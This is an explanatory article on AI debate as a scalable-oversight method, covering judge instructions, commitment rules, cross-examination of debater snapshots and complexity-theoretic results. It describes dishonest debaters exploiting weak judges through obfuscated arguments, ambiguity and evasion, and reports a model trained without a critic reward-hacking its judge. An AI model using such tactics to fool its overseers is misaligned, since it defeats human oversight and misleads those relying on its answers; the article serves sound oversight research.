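# Judge design in AI debate and cross-examination: fixed answers, reversed questions and yes/no formats

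## Debate before a weaker judge, and what its rules must guarantee

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question before a judge who knows less than either of them, and the system that persuades the judge is rewarded. Since the idea was introduced in 2018, researchers have proved theorems about it, run debates with people and with language models, and recently used it to train models. Much of this work concerns the rules of the debate, because a bad rule can let a debater win without saying anything true or even addressing the question.

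Developers need such a method because of how they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many outputs, a person or a program scores each one, and training pushes the system towards whatever scored well. Scoring is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the harder case of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and some bad choices (computing hundreds of subgroup statistics, then analysing only the most surprising) may not show in the finished paper. An overseer who scores the paper by how sound it looks will train the agent to write papers that look sound. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment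 safety case sketch based on debate*, describe as the problem of giving accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time.

### The 2018 game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI to check the first one's answers. If a person cannot see the flaw in an answer, the second AI can point it out. That criticism may itself be wrong, so the first AI should be able to reply, and the exchange continues until the dispute reaches something the person can judge.

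1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

A debater is an AI system (or a person standing in for one) that argues for an answer and earns reward when the judge decides in its favor. The judge is the person or weaker model whose decision sets that reward. The judge follows an instruction, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The protocol is the full set of rules for who speaks when, who sees what, what the judge decides, and how that decision determines the reward.

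Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full comparison of the two places. To keep debates short, a debater who abandons her line halfway ("Wait, no, Hawaii!") should lose.

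Debate relies on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend every part of a false case, while the opponent can attack the weakest part. If the claim holds, one can hope that both debaters tell the truth at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy. Irving and colleagues said that the claim is empirical and could fail in any particular setting. There is some evidence of problems, since Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative styles of argument pulled human judges towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

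In the original design, both debaters may give the same answer in step 2, so neither has to lie. Both can choose the truth and compete over who supports it better. Many experiments instead assign each debater a side, so that someone always argues for the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues did this in their own first test for a sensible reason. If an honest player beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy for a player who is free to choose.

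The test used pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and could win on any wrong guess, the honest side's rate fell to 74.4%. The pictures and the judge were the same in both versions, so the 14.5-point difference came from the commitment rule.

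### How much a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also offered a theoretical argument by analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

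With no debaters at all, the judge can settle only what *H* can work out alone. Computer scientists call this class of problems P. With one AI that supplies a solution *x* for *H* to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP, those whose "yes" answers have a proof that is quick to check even if it is slow to find. Now add an opponent. Alice picks *x*, trying to make the judge say yes; Bob sees it and picks a reply *y*, trying to make the judge say no. With best play on both sides, Alice wins exactly when there is an *x* such that for every *y* the judge accepts:

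∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each additional turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of turns can be polynomial in the question's length, debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can settle using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. The class is very large because a program with unlimited time can work through an enormous number of possibilities in little memory, provided that it handles them one at a time and reuses the same space. For example, a counter of 100 binary digits takes up almost no memory but can step through 2^100 cases, which is about 1 followed by 30 zeros. PSPACE problems include working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play and counting the primes below a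 very large number.

The prime-counting case shows how debate lets a judge settle a large question with little work. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half, and she says four in 1 to 8 and three in 9 to 16. Her figures have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob challenges the upper half, which really contains two (11 and 13). Alice must now split that range, and again at least one of her figures must be false. She says one in 9 to 12 and two in 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second figure, and she says there is one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. When Bob challenges the last pair, Alice has to name one of the two numbers as prime, say 15, and the judge divides it by three. For numbers up to 2^100, the same procedure takes about a hundred rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition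 and test one number. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob has no winning reply.

Later theory shows that the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation written as a circuit of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other either accepts them all or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the pointer and three of the written values, which total 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The paper proves that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide.

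These results assume a limited judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who can compute anything. Irving and colleagues called the PSPACE result an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach all of it. The assumption about debaters has caused particular difficulty. Bob could beat Alice on the primes because he knew which half was wrong. But as Li and colleagues recount, Elizabeth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument with a flaw that the opponent has no efficient way to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and several newer protocols are designed to avoid it for some class of questions.

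### Training with debate, and merely reading one

AI researchers use "debate" for more than one practice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish debate before a judge from methods in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. Those methods have no weaker judge to convince, so they are outside the subject here.

Even with a judge, whether anyone trains on the result matters a great deal. In an inference-only experiment, the debaters receive no further training, and the experiment tests whether reading their debate helps the judge decide. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge unopposed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both on little-known scientific and technological developments, with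 sides assigned. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain, and in some settings their accuracy fell.

The 2018 proposal was to use debate as a way to train models. The judge's decision becomes the reward, and the debaters change in response. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only the first answer.

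*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that post, uses the now common division between a proposer, which offers a solution, and a critic, which attacks it. A weaker model that stays fixed throughout training votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The experiments used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, so the judge's decisions could be checked. A model trained without a critic learned to win the judge's approval, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed there. That stability is more useful than the higher peak, because on tasks without known answers nobody could see when accuracy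 had peaked and stop training then.

A judge's errors also matter far more when models are trained on its decisions. If the models are fixed and the judge errs in a tenth of debates, the error rate stays at a tenth. If the models learn from those decisions, a debater can discover what triggers the errors and use it in every debate. Earning reward through the judge's mistakes rather than through better answers is called judge exploitation, or judge hacking.

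### What honest play must achieve

The requirement for a protocol meant for training must therefore be that some honest strategy beats every dishonest one more than half the time, not that average accuracy is high.

The figure of one half comes from symmetry, since two copies of the same strategy that take turns going first each win half their debates. If an honest strategy wins more than half its debates against every dishonest strategy, then a debater that sometimes lies will win half its debates against that honest opponent when it is honest and fewer when it lies. It would do better by never lying, so lying cannot be part of an equilibrium. But if even one dishonest strategy wins 51% of its debates against honest play, a debater trained to win has a reason to adopt it, however badly all other lies do. A judge who is wrong in three debates out of ten can therefore meet the condition if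 no liar can raise that rate above half, while a judge who is wrong in only one out of ten can fail it if those errors share a pattern that a debater can reproduce at will.

The proposer and critic have different jobs, so the condition splits into two, which Li and colleagues call by their standard names, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that when the original claim is correct, an honest proposer wins whatever the critic does. Soundness means that when the claim is false, an honest critic wins with overwhelming probability whatever the proposer does. Their protocol meets both conditions for questions that can be broken into sub-questions in a way that tolerates small errors.

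One of their examples shows how an honest critic's chance of winning can rise above one half. Alice defends a claim that is true if most published papers support it, and she says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has mislabeled at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of finding a mislabeled one. Three levels of such questions reduce his chance to 1 in 64. But an honest Alice survives every run, so the protocol can repeat the debate and rule against her if Bob catches her once. Two hundred runs give Bob about a 96% chance. If Alice instead claims that 50 of 99 papers agree with her, Bob can object that one mistaken paper would overturn her conclusion, and she loses for that reason.

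The order of "some honest strategy" and "every dishonest one" also matters. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy of Alice's had a winning reply, which could depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues prove that a single honest strategy works against every dishonest strategy, and they argue that this is a much easier target for training. Buhl and colleagues also require efficiency, meaning that honesty must still be the best policy for debaters with realistic limits on computation.

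"Every dishonest strategy" includes both studying the question to build a subtle false case and ignoring the question altogether, for instance by always answering "yes". The second kind is easy to carry out, so a debater trained under a rule that rewards it may well learn it before anything harder.

Suppose a proposer and a critic debate under the reward rule that Kenton and colleagues used, and 60 of every 100 solutions are correct. The critic answers every solution with "The argument skips a necessary step." The judge cannot tell whether a step is missing and prefers to be careful, so it rejects 70% of correct and incorrect solutions alike. This critic wins 70 debates in 100, while one that conceded the 60 correct solutions and exposed the 40 incorrect ones would win only 40. The repeated reply doesn't help the judge tell which solutions are sound, and a proposer with a correct solution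 wins only 30% of the time.

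## How the judge is told to decide

The judge in that example voted for whichever side seemed right, as most people would tell a judge to do. In 2020 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this is a poor instruction even for a judge with no bias towards caution. In theory, honest debaters win by breaking a large claim into small ones that the judge can check. According to Demski, a judge who votes for what seems true gives them no reason to do this.

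He wanted an instruction under which honest play wins once both debaters play as well as they can. The debaters must also be able to learn from the verdicts while they still play badly. And a person must be able to follow the instruction both early in training, when most of what the debaters say is wrong, and late, when most of it is right.

### A sum the judge cannot check

Demski's test case was a judge who has to sum a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time. The example came from the discussion beneath *AI safety via market making* (2020), where a commenter pointed out that debate can settle such a sum in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the list's length.

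Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the sum of 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8 and 6, which is 64. The judge has time for three additions and would need seven to find the total alone. Alice says 67 and Bob says 64. As with the primes, Alice should now give the sum of each half, and she says 33 and 34. The judge adds these and gets 67. Bob challenges the 34, which should be 31. Alice splits it into 17 for the pair 14 and 3, which is right, and 17 for the pair 8 and 6. The judge confirms that 17 and 17 make 34. Bob challenges the last pair. The judge adds 8 and 6 and gets 14, so Alice's case fails after three additions.

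### Voting for what seems true

Under the simplest rule, the judge reads the whole debate and decides for the side whose answer now seems more likely to be true.

After those three additions, the judge knows that 8 and 6 make 14, not 17 as Alice said. But nobody has checked that the first half adds up to 33 or that 14 and 3 make 17, so the judge still can't work out the total. Early in training, both debaters say many false things, so catching one in a mistake is little reason to believe the other. If Bob had answered 70, he would have been further from the truth than Alice, but he could have exposed the same mistake with the same challenges, and the judge would have done the same three additions.

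Alice also loses nothing by refusing to break up her sum. Suppose she answers 67 without a breakdown, while Bob answers 64 and gives the halves as 33 and 31. The judge can confirm that 33 and 31 make 64, but Bob could have split any total this way, such as 70 into 36 and 34. His split is evidence only if the judge believes that Alice would have attacked a false half, and under this rule the judge has no reason to believe that. Bob gains nothing from the extra figures, and he has given Alice two more things to attack.

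Trusting the debaters doesn't help either. If training has gone well, the debater who answers first will usually pick the true answer and leave its opponent to defend a false one. A judge who knows this will believe whoever answered first and dismiss the objections as probable lies. Demski wrote a mock debate in which one AI says that a sum is 92 and refuses to support the figure. Its opponent says 91 and offers the two halves, 50 and 41, but the first AI wins because of its reputation. Demski allowed that a judge with moderate trust might do better, but he wanted to see an argument for that.

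Assigning each debater a side of a yes/no question removes part of this problem, because the judge then has no reason to favor whoever spoke first. (If both debaters instead answer at once, they may give the same answer and have nothing to debate.) Demski accepted this but noted that assigning sides rules out an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth, leaving only the question of whether debate usually exposes the false side.

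Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already built a formal model of a judge who goes by the evidence. In their model the world consists of many features. The debaters give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ between 0 and 1, then take turns revealing the true values of features, *N* each. The judge starts with correct probabilities, updates them perfectly, and ends with an estimate *f*. The first debater's payoff is

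|*f* − *a*₂| − |*f* − *a*₁|

and the second debater's is the negative of that, so each wants to be closer than the other to the judge's final belief. If the true answer depends on at most *N* features, truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on *N* + 1, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

One of their constructions shows how an uninformative answer can win even when the judge is unbiased and reasons correctly. The question is whether the number of 1s among four random binary digits is odd, and each debater can reveal three features. One debater answers "one half" and reveals only irrelevant features. Its opponent reveals three of the digits, but the fourth is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the judge's estimate stays at one half. The uninformative answer matches that estimate exactly, while the true answer, which is either 0 or 1, differs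 from it by one half.

If 1s are rare, a judge asked the same question is confident after every turn and changes sides whenever someone reveals another 1, which gives the last speaker a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest swapping the order of speakers as a practical test. If the payoffs change a great deal, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. They also found that the order makes no difference when the features are independent pieces of evidence about one hidden fact.

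### The last word and the first lie

A judge could instead score the debate as many school competitions do. A statement counts as true if nobody answers it and false if someone refutes it, unless someone refutes the refutation, and so on. Alice can no longer ignore Bob's 33 and 31. But nobody can answer the final statement of a debate, so it always counts as true. If Alice speaks last, she can say that the first half comes to 36, and the judge, who can't add four numbers, must accept it. Demski dismissed the rule as rewarding whoever speaks last.

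He returned to the problem that December in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. There the judge assesses each statement on its merits as it is made. A debater gains one point for a convincing refutation and loses two when its own statement is refuted, and the debate may end at random after any turn. Suppose the debate ends with probability *p* after a false but convincing refutation, and the opponent refutes it whenever the debate continues. If a refuted debater lost only one point, the false refutation would score 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, which is always better than the zero points for conceding. With a two-point penalty it scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so conceding is better as long as *p* is below one half.

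This depends on the opponent finding a refutation. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that if honest statements also have convincing refutations, nothing in the game distinguishes them from dishonest ones. The first debater could lie and the second could concede because its honest reply might be refuted in turn. Demski agreed and withdrew most of his case for the unequal scores.

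Another rule comes from the Hawaii example, in which a debater who abandons her argument loses. The first side to say something that the judge, perhaps with the opponent's help, finds false loses. If neither side does, the judge votes for what seems true. This is close to what Irving and colleagues wanted. They held that exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments should be enough to win even if the others stand, but they worried that human judges would find this unnatural and keep believing a liar's more moving point. Demski liked the rule at first because it should train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer.

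On the list of eight numbers, this rule does the opposite of what is needed, because a debater is safest saying as little as possible. Alice says the total is 67 and stops. The judge can't add eight numbers, so it can't find her statement false. Bob says the total is 64, then gives 33 and 31 for the two halves, then the sums of the pairs, and a mistake in any of these figures loses him the debate.

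### Believing what nobody challenged

Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the 2018 proposal, replied to Demski with an instruction that depends on how much of the debate is left:

- With no steps left, the judge gives a best guess from what the debaters said.
- With *N* + 1 steps left and no challenge to any statement, the judge gives the best answer on the assumption that each debater could have defended each statement in a further debate of *N* steps.
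- If a debater does challenge a statement, the debate narrows to that statement and spends the remaining steps on it.

For the list, the judge's trust in a claim can be justified by starting from the smallest case. With no steps left, nobody can defend a false sum for a pair, because the judge can add the two numbers. With one step left, a debater supports a claim about four numbers by giving the sums of two pairs, and the judge checks that these add up to the claimed total. If the claim is false, at least one of the pair sums must be false too, and the opponent could have challenged it and won. The judge can therefore accept the claim if the opponent lets it pass. The same reasoning covers eight numbers with two steps left, and 2^(*N*+1) numbers with *N* steps left. Ten additions are enough for a list of 1,024 numbers.

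This also lets the judge infer more from an unchallenged claim when more steps remain. A claim that nobody challenged with nine steps to go has passed a much harder test than the same claim made on the last turn, when an opponent's silence means nothing. The instruction also covers Alice's refusal. Christiano said that if one debater justifies its answer, and the other neither challenges the justification nor offers its own, the first should win. A false justification may succeed for a while, but the opponent will eventually learn to challenge it.

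Christiano's team at OpenAI had been testing rules of this kind with human debaters. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report that in free-form debates about physics puzzles, the dishonest debater could dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them, and steer attention away from the weak part of their case. Even able judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

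They therefore gave debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their position with a few short claims and then object to the other's claims. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, and this repeats until the debaters reach a depth limit or no challenged objection remains. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it, and that verdict decides the entire debate. In the list example, the judge votes only on whether 8 and 6 make 17, not on 67 or 64.

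If the judge rules on only one narrow claim, a debater can get away with claims that are each true but misleading together, because the honest debater has to pick a single claim to attack and every one of them will hold. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), closed this gap by letting debaters in every round also dispute which answer is better given everything said in that round. They also stopped asking judges whether a claim is true, because sentences like "the King of France is bald" are hard to call true or false, and instead asked which of two answers to a question is better.

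### Assuming that one debater is honest

The OpenAI rules also specified what judges should believe about the debaters. One instruction was that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims, which was accurate for the experiments because one person always argued honestly. Another was to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads.

The judge of the list can now settle the total, because one debater never lies. When Alice turns out to be wrong about 8 and 6, Bob must be the honest one, so the total is 64. If both debaters accept 33 for the first half, that figure must be right. Instead of weighing two large cases against each other, the judge can look for a single lie, which Barnes and colleagues considered much easier.

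The assumption that one debater is honest will often be false in training, where both may lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't change the equilibrium, which still depends on whether honest play wins more than half its debates against every dishonest strategy. One debater is honest in each of those debates, so it doesn't matter how the judge decides between two liars.

Much of debate's theoretical power depends on how the judge is told to decide. Demski observed in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that debate reaches PSPACE only if the judge accepts claims about huge computations until someone disproves them, which he thought was a strange way for a person to behave. A judge who assesses each claim on its merits can settle only problems in the smaller class NP.

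Barnes and colleagues worried, however, that training might not reach the equilibrium. Suppose that Alice tells one lie per debate and Bob tells ten, and that a judge who finds lies on both sides tosses a coin. Each wins half their debates against the other, and each loses to a perfectly honest opponent. Bob gains nothing by cutting his ten lies to two. He would win more debates if he stopped lying completely, but a debater that improves by small changes may never get that far, because telling fewer lies doesn't help until it tells none.

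A commenter on the writeup thought debaters might still have an incentive to lie less, because if debates end when somebody catches a lie, the debater who lies more will usually get caught sooner. This seems plausible for lies about the matter in dispute. The commenter added that the incentive depends on how judges treat small errors, since a debater caught in one will argue that it is irrelevant.

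### What a missing challenge shows

Christiano did not think his instruction settled how much a judge should infer from silence. The instruction's assumption is false at the start of training, when debaters miss obvious mistakes. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. Two conflicting answers could also both survive a debate of *N* steps, and he called what the judge should conclude in that case "basically the open research question". He did not think this was the main obstacle in practice, because a good debater will choose statements it can defend in the time available.

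Concessions are harder to interpret. Under the OpenAI rules, if a debate stops early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should assume that each conceded objection would more likely than not have succeeded, and that no obvious objection to the other claims remains. Barnes and colleagues wrote that they were "pretty sure this is not a correct description of how the judge should update."

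A numerical example illustrates their reason. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and the dishonest debater raises an objection that would succeed 15% of the time. Raising it is a good move because the dishonest debater otherwise has only a 10% chance. If the honest debater challenges the objection, the outcome of the debate depends entirely on it, and the honest debater's chance of winning falls to 85%. If conceding would leave that chance at 88%, the honest debater should concede. The judge then treats the objection as probably valid, although it had only a 15% chance of succeeding. Correcting the instruction is difficult because the debaters decide whether to concede based on what the judge will infer from a concession, and what the judge should infer depends on how the debaters decide.

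Circular arguments cause a different problem. The discussion beneath *AI safety via market making* gives the example of a debater who supports "8 − 5 = 2" with "2 + 5 = 8", and supports that with the first equation. Each follows correctly from the other. An opponent can point out a short loop, but a loop longer than the debate looks to the judge like a series of sound steps. Under the late-2020 rules, a debater therefore loses a little of its score each time it chooses which claim the next round will examine. A debater who keeps doing this without reaching something the judge can confirm will lose.

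An opponent may also stay silent, or challenge the wrong claim, because it can't find the flaw. For example, Alice and Bob may debate the total of a list so long that they can add short stretches exactly but only estimate long ones. Alice overstates the total by 16 and spreads the error over 16 of the list's 1,024 short stretches, one unit in each. Bob knows that the total is too high, but his estimates are too rough to show which half contains more of the error. He has to guess which half to challenge at each of ten splits, and he ends on a false stretch with probability 16/1,024, or one in 64. Otherwise, the judge checks a true sum and rules for Alice.

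Barnes and colleagues described a counting problem of this type, and Barnes and Christiano later found that people could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) finds that it also affects natural designs that split a problem until a person can judge the pieces. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an unrefuted argument only if random challenges would probably have exposed a flaw, because the argument is either small or would take many errors to fail.

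## Cross-examination: questioning copies of a debater

A debater may know exactly what is wrong with an opponent's argument and still be unable to show it. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues met this problem once they made each debate narrow to a single claim. Debaters had 250 characters for an argument, too few to define an unfamiliar concept, so they used ambiguous phrases. When the honest debater attacked one part of an argument, the dishonest debater claimed to have meant whatever made that part true.

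Barnes and colleagues give the general form. Alice wants the judge to accept Y, and she argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two readings, and the first is true but doesn't imply Y, while the second implies Y but is false. If Bob challenges the truth of X, Alice says she meant the first reading. If he challenges the step from X to Y, she says she meant the second. The judge rules only on the part under challenge, and each part holds up on its own. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

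The judge can't simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. Narrowing the debate makes the problem worse because it removes context that helped fix each claim's meaning. If X had only two readings, Bob could ask Alice which one she meant before choosing what to attack. The tactic becomes serious when X has more readings than the debaters have space to go through.

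### The iceberg

One of the team's physics questions was about ice floating in water with a large air bubble inside. In a version with an iceberg in a tub, the dishonest debater (again called Alice) argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

An example with made-up numbers shows where this goes wrong. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so a 900-kilogram iceberg displaces 900 liters. Suppose 800 liters of the space below the waterline is ice and 100 liters is trapped air. The air escapes, water fills the hole, and the iceberg sinks lower. The air weighed almost nothing, so the iceberg still has to displace 900 liters, and it settles with 900 liters of ice below the waterline.

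If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement has risen from 800 liters to 900, as Alice said. But the water level depends on everything below the surface. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with the air, its displacement stays at 900 liters, so the tub doesn't overflow. Alice needs the first meaning for her claim that displacement increases and the second for her claim that the water spills over.

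To explain this to the judge, Bob would have to say that Alice first used the total displacement to argue that water spills, and now defends only an increase in the displacement of the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that such replies might sometimes work, but not reliably. The phrase also has more than two readings. "Displacement" could include displaced air, and "weight" could mean either mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. The researchers expected worse problems with concepts less familiar than volume.

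### Questioning a snapshot

Their remedy was cross-examination, which means questioning a snapshot of a debater, a copy from an earlier point in the debate with no access to what happened afterwards. A snapshot of Alice taken when she finished her argument includes what she wrote, but no information about which part Bob later attacked.

Under the team's rules, Bob picks an earlier claim, objection or answer of Alice's and writes a question of at most 200 characters. A copy of Alice from that moment answers under the same limit. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless Bob quotes the exchange, which he can do instead of making an argument. He may ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show. The copies can't communicate with each other.

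In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of both the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice there. His next move depends on the answers.

- The copies mostly say ice only. Bob accepts that this displacement increases and attacks the step to the spilling water, which would need the total to increase. If Alice now says that she meant the total, he shows the judge her copy's answer.
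- The copies mostly say ice and air. Bob attacks the earlier step, because the air doesn't sink lower in the water. It escapes, so the displacement of the two together hasn't increased.
- The copies refuse to answer, or say that neither option is right. Bob rephrases the question to meet their complaint. If they still avoid it, he quotes them to show that Alice is being evasive.

Barnes and colleagues thought Bob should win reliably in the first two cases, but only hoped he would in the third. They had some hope because Alice has to say something specific eventually. If a copy of Alice answers that the question "is C true?" is badly framed, Alice can't later rely on C, because Bob can quote that answer. But they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

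In another of their examples, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, both counts are correct, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but the second count is wrong, since 7 is the only prime in the range. The honest debater asks for the definition of the range in symbols and is told "greater than 5 and at most 10", so it challenges the second count. If the answer had included 5, it would have challenged adding the two counts together.

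With a snapshot of Alice, Bob can wait until he knows which of her words matters and still get the answer she would have given at the start. If he asked Alice herself after the attack had begun, she could choose the answer that suited her, and if he asked beforehand, he would have to guess which word would matter. Using a snapshot is close to making Alice commit to every detail of her argument before the debate begins, without making the judge read those details.

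One reader of the writeup wondered whether an honest debater might have the same problem, since a correct argument can use *x* to mean 4 in one place and 2 in another, after a square root step. The reader thought that showing the context would probably solve this, and the rules do tie each question to a particular piece of text.

Letting Bob choose which answer to show is a bigger risk. If copies of an honest debater give a careless answer 5% of the time, ten questions would produce at least one careless answer in about 40% of cases, and a dishonest opponent would show the judge that one. A judge told to rule against anyone caught in a contradiction would often rule against the honest debater, unless that debater could show how its other copies had answered.

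### A state too large for the judge to read

Barnes and colleagues connected ambiguity to the theoretical limit on what plain debate can settle. If the judge can read only a transcript of polynomial length, that limit is PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript can work out who wins under best play by trying every possible continuation in turn.

Problems beyond that limit involve objects too long for the transcript. For example, a computation with 2^*n* steps may have a state (the full contents of its memory at a given step) that is too long for the judge to read. If Alice makes a false claim about the final state, she should then say what the state was halfway through, as in the prime-counting debate, and Bob should attack the half that contains the error. But she can give the judge only a vague description of the halfway state.

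Bob can do this for one round. In the example, exactly one halfway state follows from the known starting state, and exactly one leads to the end that Alice claims. These two states differ in at least one bit, so Bob asks Alice for that bit, and her answer contradicts one of the two halves. After another round or so, Alice has given only vague descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Exponentially many readings of the middle may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even though no reading fits both. A polynomial number of questions is then not enough for Bob to work out which half to attack.

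A snapshot of Alice from the start of the debate makes the search possible again. Even if the state is enormous, Bob can keep his questions short by asking about one bit at a time, for example whether bit 5,000 of the state at step 3,000,000 is a 1.

1. For each bit of each state, take the answer that the snapshot would give more than half the time. Together these answers make up a complete history of the computation, although nobody ever writes it down.
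2. This history starts correctly and ends in a false state, so at least one of its steps must break the rules of the computation. (If it starts or ends differently from what Alice has claimed, Bob can already show a contradiction.)
3. Bob knows how the snapshot would answer, so he can play as if Alice had published the history. He attacks whichever half contains a bad step, and after *n* rounds a single step remains.
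4. One step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If Alice states them as the snapshot would, the judge sees that the step is wrong.
5. If she changes a bit to make the step look right, Bob asks copies of the snapshot about that bit. Each contradicts her with a probability above one half, so the chance that ten copies all agree with her is below 1 in 1,024.

According to Barnes and colleagues, this kind of cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, meaning at most 2^*p* steps, where *p* is some polynomial in the length of the question. It is the exponential-time version of NP, and its proofs may be exponentially long. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most computer scientists expect that it contains more.

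Suppose, for example, that a map has 2^100 regions, a short program can tell whether any two of them share a border, and the question is whether three colors are enough to give neighboring regions different colors. The proof of a "yes" is a list of 2^100 colors, which no judge could read. Alice says that such a coloring exists. If it doesn't, any list of colors her snapshot answers from must give two neighbors the same color. Bob asks one copy for the color of one of these neighbors and another copy for the color of the other. The judge runs the program to confirm that the regions share a border and sees that both answers are, say, red. If the copies pick colors at random, Bob asks several of them about one region until two disagree. The copies must be separate, since a single copy that saw both questions could name two different colors.

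*Weak HCH accesses EXP* lists proposals by complexity class, and debate with cross-examination is the only one in NEXP, the highest class listed. Learning by imitation is in P, and plain debate is in PSPACE. AI safety via market making and several related proposals reach EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The proof of the NEXP result is in a separate document, which one commenter found hard to parse and asked to see restated in standard terms. Later theoretical work has accepted the result.

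### When the debaters' time is limited

The NEXP argument needs debaters with unlimited computing power, because Bob has to find one bad step in an exponentially long history. By the end of 2020, the team had decided, because of the obfuscated arguments problem, that real debaters could not be relied on to do this. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only what that amount of work could verify. Problems that can be verified this way form the class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and make an occasional error.

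A reader then proposed a simpler method, in which each debater writes out its whole argument in advance, in language the judge can understand, and may quote short passages from the other's text during the debate. The reply was that this works and is "close to how I imagine we'd actually run debate in practice", but that it covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down.

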